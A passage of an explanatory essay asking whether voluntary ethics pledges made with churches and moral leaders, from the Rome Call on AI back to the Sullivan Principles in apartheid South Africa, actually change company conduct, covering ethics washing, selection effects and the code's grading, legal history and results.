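# Do voluntary ethics pledges made with churches and moral leaders constrain companies?

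## What it means for a pledge to constrain a company

A voluntary pledge is a public promise about conduct that a company has no legal duty to make or keep. Companies have made such pledges about wages, pollution, advertising, privacy and artificial intelligence. Many pledge alone, while others involve a moral authority, a person or body whose approval carries ethical weight with the public, such as a church, a pope, a Nobel peace laureate or the United Nations. The moral authority that writes, hosts or approves a pledge is its endorser, and a company that signs is a signatory.

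A well-known early case is the Sullivan Principles of 1977, a code that the Baptist minister Leon Sullivan drew up with American companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. By 2002 companies, business councils, churches and trade unions had designed scores of corporate codes, according to *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman, 2003). The codes differed in origin and purpose, but under all of them companies complied voluntarily, and internal auditors or private organisations did the checking that state inspectors would otherwise do.

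AI companies have since taken up the practice. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics alongside a Vatican academy in 2020. In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several religions in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) describes the event as a surprising turn for an industry long sceptical of organised religion. Fauria's *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) points out that there has been little public scrutiny of what the companies hope to gain.

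Companies could gain legitimacy from a pledge, meaning public acceptance that their conduct is proper. Legitimacy is worth money because it can ward off protests, boycotts or laws. The public hopes for constraint, a change in conduct that costs the company something and would not have happened without the pledge. A promise to keep doing what is already profitable is therefore not a constraint, and neither is a reform that a new law was about to force on the company. A pledge can produce both constraint and legitimacy, since a company may accept a real cost because it wants a good name. The worry is that a company will gain the good name without accepting the cost.

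### How an endorser could change what a company does

An endorser might influence a company through the consciences of people who work there. Some executives and engineers share the endorser's faith or respect the person, and may find it harder to approve a project after publicly promising a bishop that they would not. An employee with doubts can also cite the pledge in a meeting. Outsiders can almost never observe this influence, so claims about it are hard to check. The effect also depends on whether the people with scruples make the decisions.

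A pledge also gives critics a public standard. Without one, a campaigner has to argue what proper conduct would be and then show that the company fell short of it. Once the company has signed, the campaigner only has to show that it fell short, and can ask the endorser to say so too. Business ethicists describe corporate codes similarly, as benchmarks for judging behaviour. Seidman objects that this argument assumes outsiders can see more than they do. A benchmark is of little use to a critic who doesn't know what happens in a distant factory or inside unreleased software.

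Another constraint is leverage over people the company needs. Customers are the usual example and probably the weakest. Seidman notes that advocates of codes cite telephone surveys in which two thirds of American consumers say they care about how their goods are made, but these surveys don't measure what people buy. Boycotts have worked better against clothing shops that sell to students, such as the Gap, than against Wal-Mart, whose customers may watch prices more closely. They work badly when the product is a component of something else, because shoppers never see its label.

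Investors are fewer than shoppers and easier to organise, and some of them are churches. A church that owns shares in a company can press it without having to persuade millions of shoppers. In 1967 the Episcopal Church's convention resolved to use the church's investments to support social justice, and in 1971 several Protestant denominations funded an Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility to press companies through churches' shares.

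Employees can also put pressure on a company. In 1970 a black couple who both worked at Polaroid discovered that the company supplied film for the passes that black South Africans had to carry under apartheid. They publicised this, especially among their co-workers in Massachusetts, and forced Polaroid to block its sales in South Africa. Seidman's account of the episode includes no pledge or clergyman, so it is evidence only that employees can change a company's conduct. An endorser whom employees respect might be able to draw on the same pressure.

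### How an endorsement could make things worse

The same respect for the endorser can also reduce pressure on the company. Critics who trust them may relax, and legislators may conclude that the industry is already dealing with the problem, so the company may change less than it would have without the endorsement.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the central step of this argument by experiment. They asked voters, environmental activists and government officials how far they supported strict environmental rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then asked again after describing voluntary action by the companies. This action varied in depth (containers with 70% or only 30% recycled content) and in breadth (all companies or only half taking part). Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined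 to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when the whole industry joined.

In simulations reported in Malhotra (2019), the side in favour of regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did not regulate themselves, 16% when every company made a shallow commitment, and 4% when every company made a deep one. Shallow commitments therefore achieved about four fifths of the reduction that deep ones did. These results reflect responses to hypothetical packaging policies rather than votes in a legislature, and the experiments involved no church or pope. Still, if people attend more to how many companies have signed than to what the companies have promised, a respected endorser who gathers many signatures for a vague text may considerably help the industry avoid regulation.

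How much damage a pledge does depends on whether a law was coming. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an article in the Review of Economic Studies, models activists, firms and a regulator, and finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. When no regulator is active in its model, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and activists gain at the firms' expense. A pledge therefore has a different effect in a country whose government would never have acted than it does when a bill is already in committee. Critics of the Rome Call suspected that it was delaying a law, according to The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020).

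### Ethics washing and decoupling

People who suspect this often call it ethics washing, by analogy with greenwashing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade's *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* searched a large academic database in April 2024 and found only 20 English-language documents that used the term in the title, abstract or keywords. Some scholars define ethics washing by intention, such as talking about ethics in order to improve public relations or hold off regulation. Others define it by behaviour. Biddle and colleagues take the second approach and define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways sufficiently aligned with the signal, because outsiders can observe conduct but not motives. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, leans the same way in Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, where she wonders whether it makes sense to try to work out if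 executives mean what they say.

Biddle and colleagues' main example is an advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it apply its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's research teams were free to ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following criticism of its membership. Biddle and colleagues attribute the council's weakness to its structure, since its members could have been serious about ethics. They adopt a theory of organisations in which a unit has power only if removing it would seriously disrupt the rest of the organisation.

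Their definition misses companies that promise only what they already do. Such a company's conduct matches what it signals, and it still gains approval. For judging endorsers, this case matters as much as outright hypocrisy, so ethics washing here means using an ethical pledge to gain legitimacy without changing conduct, whether or not the company breaks its word.

Decoupling is an older idea from the study of organisations. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* says it is commonly understood as a gap between policy and practice, in which head office adopts a rule and daily work goes on as before. This can happen without a wish to deceive. A company may lack the staff to carry out the policy, or its managers in one country may never have read it. Unlike ethics washing, decoupling needs no audience, so a company that quietly ignores an internal policy has decoupled even though it has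 won no public credit.

### Why keeping a promise is not the same as being constrained by it

The share of signatories that keep a pledge does not show how much it constrains them, because they may have promised only what was easy to do. Political scientists met the same problem with treaties in the 1990s. Several had found that states generally comply with the treaties they sign, with very little enforcement, and had drawn hopeful conclusions. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in a district that has cut its rehearsals by 75% and in one that has not, hears equally few wrong notes in both, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces.

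States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to violate. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it, so high compliance with a shallow treaty is no achievement. Companies have even more freedom than states in choosing their pledges, because they often help to write them.

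Another difficulty is that signatories may differ from other companies before they sign, which is called the selection effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that some companies in an industry have pledged to respect a rule, and inspectors find that signatories break it 10% of the time and the others 20%. The endorser could truthfully announce that signatories break the rule half as often. But inspectors had found the same rates in both groups, 10% and 20%, in the years before anyone signed. The pledge had no effect on behavior, and the better-behaved companies were simply the ones willing to sign, perhaps because it required so little of them.

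The pledge's estimated effect is the change among signatories minus the change among the others over the same period, or (10 − 10) − (20 − 20) = 0. If the signatories had also started at 20%, the result would have been (10 − 20) − (20 − 20) = −10, or ten percentage points fewer breaches, and the pledge would look like a constraint. If both groups had improved by ten points, the result would again be zero, and the improvement would likely be due to something that affected both, such as a new law.

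Real data can look very like the invented case. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) studied Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which states promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, and concluded that the commitment itself had little constraining power. In the yearly records from 1967 to 1997, states that had signed imposed restrictions about 26% of the time, against 76% for states that had not. But among states that later signed, the share imposing restrictions had already dropped from 70% to 31% roughly four years before they signed. With other measurable factors held constant, states within four years of signing behaved no differently from states that had already signed.

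Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, disputed this, arguing that a treaty can both screen and constrain its members. The IMF pressed members to remove their restrictions before urging them to sign, so part of the early improvement may have been preparation for signing. Similarly, if a company improves its factories to qualify for a code, the code deserves some credit. A fair comparison therefore starts before the company expected to make the pledge, a period for which there are often no records.

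Comparing signatories with other companies can also miss harm that an endorsement might cause. In the invented industry, suppose that legislators had a bill ready that would have cut breaches to 5% at every company, and that they dropped it because the pledge reassured them. The subtraction still gives zero, since neither group changed. Yet signatories now break the rule twice as often as they would have under the law, and the other companies four times as often.

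### Five questions to ask of a pledge

Assessing a particular pledge requires knowing how exact the promise was, who monitored it, what consequences a breach had, what changed at the signatories compared with similar companies that did not sign, and what other pressure the signatories were under at the time.

To constrain a company, a pledge must first be exact, because a vague promise is nearly impossible to break. Critics can check whether a company kept a promise to "delete customer recordings after 30 days", but "respect privacy" gives them nothing to measure. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues were answering thought most breaches were unintentional, and listed ambiguous wording among the main causes of non-compliance, alongside limited capacity and changing circumstances.

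The monitor is whoever checks whether signatories keep the pledge. According to Seidman, American students and campaigners in the late 1990s were asking who monitored factories, who paid for the monitoring, who set the standards and who read the reports. Many companies hire accountancy firms, whose staff generally lack the skills to detect toxic chemicals in a workplace. Churches that endorse a pledge are not obviously better monitors, since few employ inspectors and a church that has lent its name to a pledge has some reason not to look for embarrassing violations. Pope Leo XIV told a Vatican meeting in October 2026 that the principles for AI are already known but that institutions with independent oversight and clear accountability are missing, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026).

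Treaty scholars disagree about how much punishment matters in getting states to keep their commitments. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that persuasion, technical help and openness work better than punishment. Downs and colleagues answered with a model of two states that agree to cut tariffs and are tempted to cheat. A threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37%. If companies resemble states in this respect, a pledge with no penalty can hold only as long as it demands little. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract, a sale of shares by a pension fund or a public rebuke from the endorser.

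A comparison with similar companies is the hardest evidence to get, for the reasons the invented example and the IMF data show. Without one, the best substitute is usually a record of what the signatories were doing before anyone proposed the pledge.

If a company's conduct changes after it signs a pledge, the most likely alternative explanation is other pressure. Companies tend to sign ethical codes when a boycott is spreading, a strike has made the news or a legislature has begun hearings, and any of these might have changed their conduct without a pledge. The pressure and the pledge can also depend on each other, since a boycott needs a demand and a code can supply one. In that case, the code's share of the credit depends on whether the company conceded more, or kept its concessions longer, than it would have under the boycott alone.

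## The Sullivan Principles: how the code was written, graded and enforced

Apartheid, South Africa's system of legal racial segregation from 1948 to 1994, governed factories as well as voting and housing. Job reservation rules kept the more skilled and better-paid jobs for white workers. Pass laws controlled where black people could live and look for work, and the migrant labour system separated many workers from their families. Until 1979 the law did not count black workers as employees, which shut their unions out of official bargaining, as Webb explains in *An Exercise in the Art of the Possible* (2023). About 350 American companies operated in the country in the late 1970s. Any company that obeyed the law discriminated, so their American critics had to decide whether to demand better treatment of black workers or complete withdrawal.

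### Leon Sullivan and General Motors

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister in Philadelphia, had already extracted promises from businesses. In 1962 he and several hundred other clergymen launched a consumer boycott that forced the city's Chamber of Commerce and 300 business owners to pledge to hire unemployed black people, according to Huber's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* (1984). Huber wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and opposed making the code compulsory. Sullivan later founded a job-training organisation that by the late 1970s ran 160 centres in 40 states, mostly with government money.

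In late 1970 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and a group of young lawyers were demanding that General Motors appoint black directors. The company invited Sullivan to join its board, and he became its first black director. His first meeting as a director was the annual shareholder meeting of May 1971, where an Episcopalian bishop presented a resolution calling on General Motors to leave South Africa. According to Seidman, no shareholder had ever put such a resolution to a company. Sullivan gave an impromptu speech in support, and the resolution won 1.29% of the shares voted. The company's 95-year-old patriarch, who had attended these meetings since 1913, had never seen a director vote against management. The other directors snubbed Sullivan for months afterwards.

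Over the next five years Sullivan moved away from withdrawal. When he visited South Africa in 1975, American managers and a few moderate black leaders suggested he ask companies to give workers there the same conditions they offered in the United States. Levy's *Black Power in the Boardroom* (2019) presents the resulting code as an alternative to sanctions and divestment, based on the idea that companies could sponsor black empowerment. Levy thinks both the activists who called Sullivan a sell-out and the companies that advertised his code missed how complicated his negotiations with white executives were.

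Those negotiations began in January 1976, when Sullivan invited the chairman of IBM, the chief executive of General Motors and 17 other executives to help him design a code. Seidman writes that they hoped the code would ease pressure from activists and ward off American laws limiting investment in South Africa, but insisted that Sullivan could not expect them to break apartheid law. The chief executive of 3M promised to conform as far as South African law and government policy allowed. In February 1977 Mobil's president warned Sullivan that interfering in another country's sovereignty would invite a confrontation between governments.

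### Six principles and what they left out

Sullivan launched the code on 1 March 1977 with twelve signatories. They promised:

1. to end racial segregation in eating areas, washrooms and workplaces;
2. to treat all employees fairly and equally in employment;
3. to pay the same for equal or comparable work over the same period;
4. to set up training that would prepare black and other non-white workers, in substantial numbers, for supervisory, administrative, clerical and technical jobs;
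5. to put more of these workers into management and supervisory posts;
6. to improve employees' lives outside work, in areas such as housing, transport, schooling, recreation and health.

None of the six principles contained a number or a date. The promise on segregation was easy to check, but it may have demanded little. In April 1977 Union Carbide wrote to Sullivan that four of its six mining and manufacturing sites had no "whites-only" signs, that a fifth had taken them down a year earlier and that the sixth had done so the week before. One sign remained, on a women's toilet at the Johannesburg head office, where the company had met resistance. Union Carbide added that it wanted to keep the matter quiet. The letter suggests that most of the change at the company came before the code, although Sullivan had been talking to companies for over a year by then and may have prompted some of it.

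Sullivan's critics objected more to what the code left out. The 1977 version did not ask companies to recognise black workers' unions, apparently because several important companies refused to allow such a principle. It also did not ask them to ignore job reservation, or to challenge the pass laws and the migrant labour system. These omissions weakened the promises the code did contain. Its promise of equal pay for equal work, for example, cost a company little where black and white workers did different jobs. In 1982, according to the Cape Times, a union at Ford's South African plant complained to the company that 78% of its black workers were in job categories with no white workers, and that white workers held 98.5% of the jobs in the top category.

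### How the code grew

Sullivan kept adding to the code through what he called amplifications, and had made three by 1984. "The Principles get tougher and more stringent all the time," he said. In the code's early years, he extended it to support workers' freedom of association and to give employees a say in how companies spent money on black communities. In 1979 the South African government began to admit black workers to the official bargaining system, so a company that accepted a black union after that was also following the law.

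The largest addition concerned apartheid itself. An advisory group of companies helped Sullivan draft it from July 1984, and the signatories adopted it unanimously on 12 December, according to Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985). It committed them to lobby the government directly and to "work to eliminate laws and customs which impede social and political justice", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* (1986). Companies that would not promise to disobey apartheid law in 1977 had now promised to campaign against it. An Upjohn executive who helped write the new duty said the political atmosphere had probably made it easier to accept. The new duty still did not bar companies from paying taxes to the government or selling strategic goods to the South African military. In May 1985 Sullivan gave the government two years to abolish apartheid.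 When it did not, he disowned the code, though he returned to the idea with the Global Sullivan Principles of 1999.

The number of signatories rose unevenly. Seidman counts 78 in 1977 and Huber 146 by 1983. That year Sullivan's organisation began to insist on a fee and removed 29 or 30 companies, mostly because they would not pay. The official total was 118 American signatories in October 1983 and 128 signatories of all nationalities a year later. Multinational Monitor counted 157 in June 1985. Later historians give lower figures (112 in 1985 according to Seidman, and a peak of 150 according to Webb), perhaps because some counts leave out companies that had signed but not yet reported. The list in the October 1985 report, reprinted as the *List of Signatory Companies by Rating Category*, names about 180 companies, about 60 of them new.

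### How Arthur D. Little graded the companies

In 1978 Sullivan hired Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to assess the signatories. The Industry Support Unit, which represented the signatories, paid the firm about $18,000 a month. The unit's chairman was an executive of Mobil, itself a signatory. From 1983 each company had to contribute an amount that depended on its worldwide sales. In 1984 the charge ran from $1,000 for firms with little or no business in South Africa to $7,000 for those with sales above $1 billion. The companies therefore paid for their own monitor, and they also helped decide what it looked for. Task forces of their representatives contributed to the yearly questionnaire, and Sullivan negotiated higher standards with them.

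By 1984 the questionnaire was 55 pages long, with over 100 questions and eight pages of guidance for accountants. Huber reports that many companies spent more than $100,000 on the paperwork. The companies filled it in themselves, and Arthur D. Little did not independently research whether the answers were true, though its staff visited South Africa every year. Arthur D. Little's *Eighth Report on the Signatory Companies to the Sullivan Principles* (1984) states that each company's accountants checked four figures: total payroll, number of employees, how far the lowest wage exceeded a local subsistence level, and total spending on education, training and community projects. The accountants did not have to judge whether a workplace was desegregated or its benefits equal.

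In the first of two grading stages, a company had to meet nine "basic requirements" covering the principles on segregation, fair employment and equal pay. These included supporting black workers' right to join a union, discussing the code with employees and telling them the company's grade. Most of the requirements had no numerical threshold, but the lowest wage had to be at least 30% above what a university had calculated as the minimum for a family of five or six. That minimum, which allowed a black person two pairs of underwear and three pairs of socks a year, averaged 272 rand (about $182) a month in 1984, so the required wage was about 354 rand.

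Every company that sent in the full questionnaire in 1984 reported that it had desegregated its facilities, accepted unions and paid equally for equal work. Three companies failed the basic requirements, all on minimum pay, the one requirement set as a number, which accountants checked. The wage floor may also have been the most expensive requirement to meet, but a 100% success rate on everything that companies vouched for themselves is hard to take at face value.

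Companies that passed then received up to 60 points for progress on training, promotion and life outside work. Arthur D. Little set the cut-offs between grades after seeing the spread of scores, which ran from 1 to 54 in 1984. It graded companies against one another, so a company that did as much as the year before could fall a grade because others had done more. The firm did not publish the scores, because that "would imply the rating process is more sophisticated than it actually is". Reid Weedon, who ran the process, admitted to Huber that it meant "comparing apples and potatoes".

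Later accounts disagree about what the grades were called. Seidman, for instance, gives the top one as "making acceptable progress" and the third as "did not report". The Eighth Report itself has the following:

| Category | Label in the 1984 report | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| I | Making Good Progress | 32 |
| IIA | Making Progress, based on full report | 44 |
| IIB | Making Progress, based on short form | 7 |
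| IIIA | Needs to Become More Active: low points | 19 |
| IIIB | Needs to Become More Active: failed basic requirements | 3 |
| IIIC | Needs to Become More Active: did not report | 10 |
| IV | Endorsers | 24 |
| V | New signatories | 11 |
| VII | Headquarters outside the United States | 2 |

The column totals more than 128 because some companies had several subsidiaries with different grades. "Endorsers" are signatory companies with few or no employees in South Africa, or only a minority stake in a business there. The October 1985 list keeps the labels for the three main grades. The wording was always gentle, and even a company that had sent in no report was graded only as needing to become more active.

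The monitor could still be strict about small details. Loctite, an American maker of industrial fasteners, received a failing grade in 1982, partly because it paid two partially disabled workers $10 a month less than the required minimum. According to the company, Weedon visited the plant and agreed with how it had handled the matter, but the grade stood. Companies had two and a half weeks to contest a grade before it became final for the year.

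Companies were expelled for refusing to pay, but not for bad grades. None of the 29 companies that the Eighth Report describes as removed had held either of the two passing grades in the previous two years, and nine had never reported. Removing them therefore raised the share of signatories with passing grades without any company changing its behavior, a selection effect caused by companies leaving.

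The people the code was meant to help had no part in the grading. According to Seidman, Arthur D. Little never sought comments from unions, employee committees or the communities that received company money. They could not have spoken freely on every point, because advocating disinvestment was a criminal offence in South Africa, as the Rand Daily Mail noted in *Facing up to a two-way disinvestment backlash* (1985). After Arthur D. Little reported that Ford was "making good progress", Ford asked its union for an opinion, and the union called the code a "toothless package".

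### Why companies cared about the grades

Sullivan and the companies had planned to keep each company's answers private and publish one composite report on all the signatories' progress instead of individual grades, but investors made that impossible.

On 16 June 1976, while Sullivan and the executives were still drafting, police in Soweto, a black township outside Johannesburg, fired on a student demonstration and set off a national uprising. By the following spring, American students were occupying university buildings and demanding that their universities sell shares in companies with South African investments. Harvard responded in 1977 with "selective investment", keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and other universities followed. The only available way to identify these companies was the code that Sullivan had published in March 1977. A composite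 report could not distinguish between companies, so Arthur D. Little began to grade them one by one.

Pension funds, cities and state legislatures adopted similar rules over the next 15 years. Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* records that companies that did not follow the code became targets for divestment. By 1984 Connecticut had written the code into state law, and Philadelphia and Washington had passed their own laws on investment in South Africa. Huber counted 66 disinvestment bills before 24 states and localities, and estimated that $200 billion in state and municipal pension money was at stake. An investors' newsletter routinely printed the grades, and companies with failing grades were flooded with enquiries.

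It is less clear how much money a low grade cost a company. Studies at the time suggested that a change of grade did not greatly affect share prices. Even so, many head offices tied their South African managers' bonuses to the grade. An officer of Reader's Digest in South Africa recalled that conscience moved some of the top executives, but that the business required all of them to get a top grade. A good grade was also a useful defence. When Multinational Monitor surveyed the fifty largest American industrial companies in 1985, most of those operating in South Africa were quick to mention that they had signed the code and received high ratings.

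The companies that Sullivan's organisation removed in 1983 show how much membership depended on outside pressure. Loctite's general counsel had called the compulsory fee "low-grade blackmail", and Simplicity Pattern, which made sewing patterns, had said that its small South African operation did not justify the expense. In September 1984 Huber could find only five companies that had joined since the previous year's report. Then the American campaign against investment in South Africa grew quickly, reaching what the Rand Daily Mail called "unprecedented heights" by December. By October 1985 the list had about sixty new names, including Loctite and Simplicity. They joined even though the fee remained and the code had become more demanding, because staying out had become riskier.

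Since the grade mattered so much, managers studied how to raise it. Many complained that the process was opaque, but the Eighth Report prints the distribution of points:

| Area | For amounts and numbers | For quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education for people the company did not employ | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Training and promotion of employees | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Community development | 10 | 10 | 20 |

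So two thirds of the points were for things that happened outside the company. In education and community development, the points for the amount given depended on a company's giving as a share of its payroll, compared with other companies. Suppose two companies each have a payroll of 10 million rand. One gives 100,000 rand to a school that its employees chose, and the other gives 300,000 rand to schools it has never visited. The second company ranks higher, at 3% against 1%. The points for quality could partly correct this, because the assessors considered the number of pupils helped and the involvement of the company's staff, but they relied on the company's own description.

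Training and promoting black employees earned points more slowly than donating money, and it depended on having jobs to fill. During South Africa's recession, vacancies at reporting companies fell from 13,711 in the Fifth Report to 6,217 in the Eighth. Seidman writes that managers had learned within five years that spending on black communities was the way to get a good grade, and that by the mid-1980s signatories were competing to pay for classrooms and ambulances. Some managers had resisted at first, including one executive who objected to "adopting" a township school because so many black employees opposed what the government allowed such schools to teach. In the year to June 1984, signatories' spending on community development rose from 5.3 million to 7.9 million rand, while their workforce shrank by 2%.

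Sal Marzullo of Mobil, who chaired the Industry Support Unit, criticised the questionnaire as a "shotgun approach" in which each company tried to collect as many points as it could. He wanted it to reward companies for providing qualified teachers as well as new classrooms. Spending on this scale was a constraint in the sense used here, because the companies would probably not have spent the money otherwise, but the scoring directed it towards whatever was easiest to count.

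### From private code to legal duty

Sullivan doubted that a voluntary code was enough. In September 1981 he told a congressional subcommittee that companies "have no social conscience; they have balance sheets". He supported a bill by Representative Stephen Solarz that would require every American company in South Africa to sign the principles, with on-site inspections and penalties for those that refused. He also backed a bill by Representative William Gray to stop most new investment. By 1984 the two bills had become joint amendments to a trade law, with fines of up to $1 million and prison terms.

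The companies that had praised the code opposed making it compulsory. A Ford executive called Solarz's proposal a "bureaucratic monstrosity", and General Motors argued that the principles were all the more impressive for being voluntary. The Reagan administration also used the code as an argument against legislation. In March 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz urged companies that had not signed to do so without delay, and Huber writes that the State Department apparently believed universal voluntary compliance would make the law unnecessary. The administration was pursuing as policy an effect that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz later reproduced in their packaging experiments, in which voluntary action by companies reduced support for a law.

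On 9 September 1985, with Congress close to passing a stronger sanctions bill, President Ronald Reagan issued Executive Order 12532. It set out a code similar to Sullivan's, including the right to organise, for American firms that employed at least 25 people in South Africa. Firms that did not follow the code faced a mild penalty. After the end of 1985, federal agencies would no longer intercede with foreign governments to help their exports. This could hurt companies that sold aircraft or power stations to governments, but it had little effect on those that sold consumer goods such as toothpaste.

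The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which Congress passed over Reagan's veto in October 1986, went further. It required any American employer of at least 25 people in South Africa to implement a code of conduct. Like Sullivan's, the code covered desegregation, fair employment, equal pay, training, promotion and living conditions outside work. It also covered a minimum wage that took account of a family's needs and the right of all employees to organise. Loss of export help remained a penalty, but a company that wilfully violated the Act also risked a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual risked a fine of up to $50,000 or ten years in prison.

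The Act also covered companies that had never signed Sullivan's code, such as Dun and Bradstreet. Its chief in South Africa had told the New York Times in 1983 that signing would be hypocrisy because the firm had integrated its operation long before Sullivan wrote the code. The duty applied only while a company employed people in South Africa, so one that sold its subsidiary there no longer had to follow a code.

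## The Sullivan Principles: what changed in South Africa and who benefited

Most of the figures on what the Sullivan Principles achieved come from reports that signatories sent to Arthur D. Little, the consulting firm that graded them. Supporters and critics of the code have interpreted some of the same figures differently. Because the firm collected data only from signatories, its reports can show that a workplace changed, but not whether it changed more than workplaces whose owners hadn't signed. Evidence from unions, workers and a few economists provides a partial check.

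### Canteens, promotions and pay

Desegregation is the best-documented improvement. Most American signatories began with it, according to Seidman, and not all of the evidence comes from managers. Webb reports that in November 1979 more than a thousand black workers at Ford's Port Elizabeth plants refused to buy food at work until certain white employees withdrew claims that black workers abused the integrated facilities. The dispute could only arise because Ford had opened those facilities to everyone.

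Other companies were slower. Chris Bonner, an organiser for the Chemical Workers' Industrial Union, remembers that Colgate-Palmolive still had separate toilets and canteens when its workers approached her union around 1980, although Arthur D. Little gave the company its highest grade. In August 1980 Ray Denison, an official of an international trade union federation, told a committee of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, that a manager could easily desegregate a building on paper by replacing a "Whites Only" sign with "Senior Staff Only", which had the same effect wherever all the senior staff were white.

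Promotion mattered more than removing segregation signs. Across all the signatories, the share of supervisory staff whom the reports classed as black, coloured (the apartheid category that included people of mixed ancestry) or Asian rose from 3% in 1977 to 16% in 1993. The share grew fivefold, but by less than one percentage point a year, in a country where these groups made up the great majority of the population. Seidman adds that the reports used racial categories vaguely. The total could have grown mainly through the promotion of Indian and coloured staff, who faced different forms of discrimination from African workers.

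The rise from 3% to 16% also can't be read as a measure of promotions alone, because many signatories joined or left in between, so the two percentages describe different groups of companies. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies with equal numbers of supervisors, 4% of supervisors are not white in half the companies and 16% in the other half, so the average is 10%. If the first half then leave South Africa, the average among the rest rises to 16% without a single promotion. The companies that actually left may not have been the ones with lower percentages.

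Workers' accounts suggest that progress was slow. Mpumelelo Cilibe, who worked at Ford, wrote that some black graduates became management trainees but never managers. General Motors (GM) promoted some black workers but upgraded white hourly workers at the same time, which kept the gap between them. When Mlungwana Mini, a black GM employee, interviewed for a skilled trade, he was told that it was for "the English". He did not get the promotion until 1985.

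At the start, unskilled black workers in South Africa earned a quarter of what unskilled white workers did, according to a survey of 50,000 employees reported in 1978. Seidman found no evidence that the signatories narrowed the gap between average black and white wages. The code's minimum wage may have raised the lowest pay without narrowing that gap much, since averages also depend on who holds the skilled jobs.

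### Unions and donations

In 1979 Sullivan called on signatories to recognise and negotiate with registered unions that represented black workers. Over roughly the next three years, by Webb's count, only nine American companies signed formal recognition agreements with such unions. In 1982, 31 companies received the top grade, so at least 22 of them had no such agreement. Hewlett-Packard argued that it should not be asked to recognise a union in South Africa because it had never recognised one anywhere. Another signatory told Arthur D. Little that "we do not believe unions to be necessary or desirable".

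Signatories that dealt with unions preferred the less political ones. Elizabeth Schmidt, an American activist and scholar who became the code's best-known critic, calculated from Arthur D. Little's sixth report that they had recognised three times as many government-registered unions as unregistered ones. The unregistered unions were more willing to challenge apartheid outside the workplace.

According to Seidman, union activists in the 1980s could not tell signatories from other multinationals. Black unionists asked about the Sullivan Principles in the mid-1980s most often replied, "The what?" Signatories were no more likely to let union stewards move freely around a plant and no less likely to call the police during a strike. Fluor, an American company that built a coal-to-oil plant, fired nearly 6,500 striking African workers, whom the authorities then forcibly sent to the "homelands",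 territories the government had set aside for black people.

Some who did know the code thought it made organizing harder. Nelson Mthombeni, president of the National Union of Textile Workers, complained that some American companies used it to keep unions out by telling workers that the canteens were integrated and there was no discrimination left to fight.

The companies were more generous outside the factory. Seidman says they spent more than $15 million on health, education, community development, training and black businesses from 1977 to June 1985, but gives no source.

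The benefits of this spending are harder to judge. The money paid for classrooms, ambulances, housing projects and football teams, but Arthur D. Little never measured their effects. Seidman found no evidence that consulting employees became an important part of managers' decisions. Companies also overlooked what they were best placed to offer. Reader's Digest, for example, adopted schools and bought ambulances for black hospitals, but apparently never considered running anti-racist articles in its magazine.

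Some of the intended beneficiaries were grateful. In 1983 one wrote to Sullivan that black people saw the code as "a ray of sunshine", and in 1986 a group of employees at White Hall Products wrote that they hoped their children might benefit. The letter writers are not a representative sample, though. At a forum of black managers in Johannesburg in June 1985, black participants said that American companies were not seriously confronting apartheid and had done little in most areas.

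### Two assessments of the code

In the main statistical study, *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, Bernasek and Porter (1997) examined how far a sample of American signatories had improved employment growth, wages and promotion into supervisory and management jobs for workers who were not white. They judged the code's impact "modest at best" and concluded that private pressure had not been a powerful force for social change. Seidman's statement about the wage gap cites an earlier version of this study, so it is not a separate finding.

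On the other side, Sethi and Williams (2000), in *Corporate Compliance with the Sullivan Principles*, assessed whether the companies had achieved the scheme's goals. They used the scheme's own auditing and monitoring instruments, and also considered the companies' efforts from the recipients' point of view. Webb describes their overall assessment as generally positive. Sethi and Williams had both been closely involved in Sullivan's work in South Africa, and Williams later served on the code's board. However, they thought that relying on Arthur D. Little had weakened the monitoring, and they blamed corporate pressure for that decision. Seidman took the figures on supervisors from their book, so at least on promotion the two sides argue from the same numbers.

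Much of the disagreement comes from what each side measured. The scheme gave two thirds of its progress points for work outside the company, so a company that built ten classrooms and promoted nobody would score well. The same company would do badly in Bernasek and Porter's study, which looked at jobs and pay. Both kinds of evidence help show whether the code constrained its signatories, because a donation that a company would not otherwise have made is a cost. But a black worker who wanted a better job gained little from such a donation. Measured by jobs and pay, the less favourable assessment seems right.

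### How much would have changed anyway

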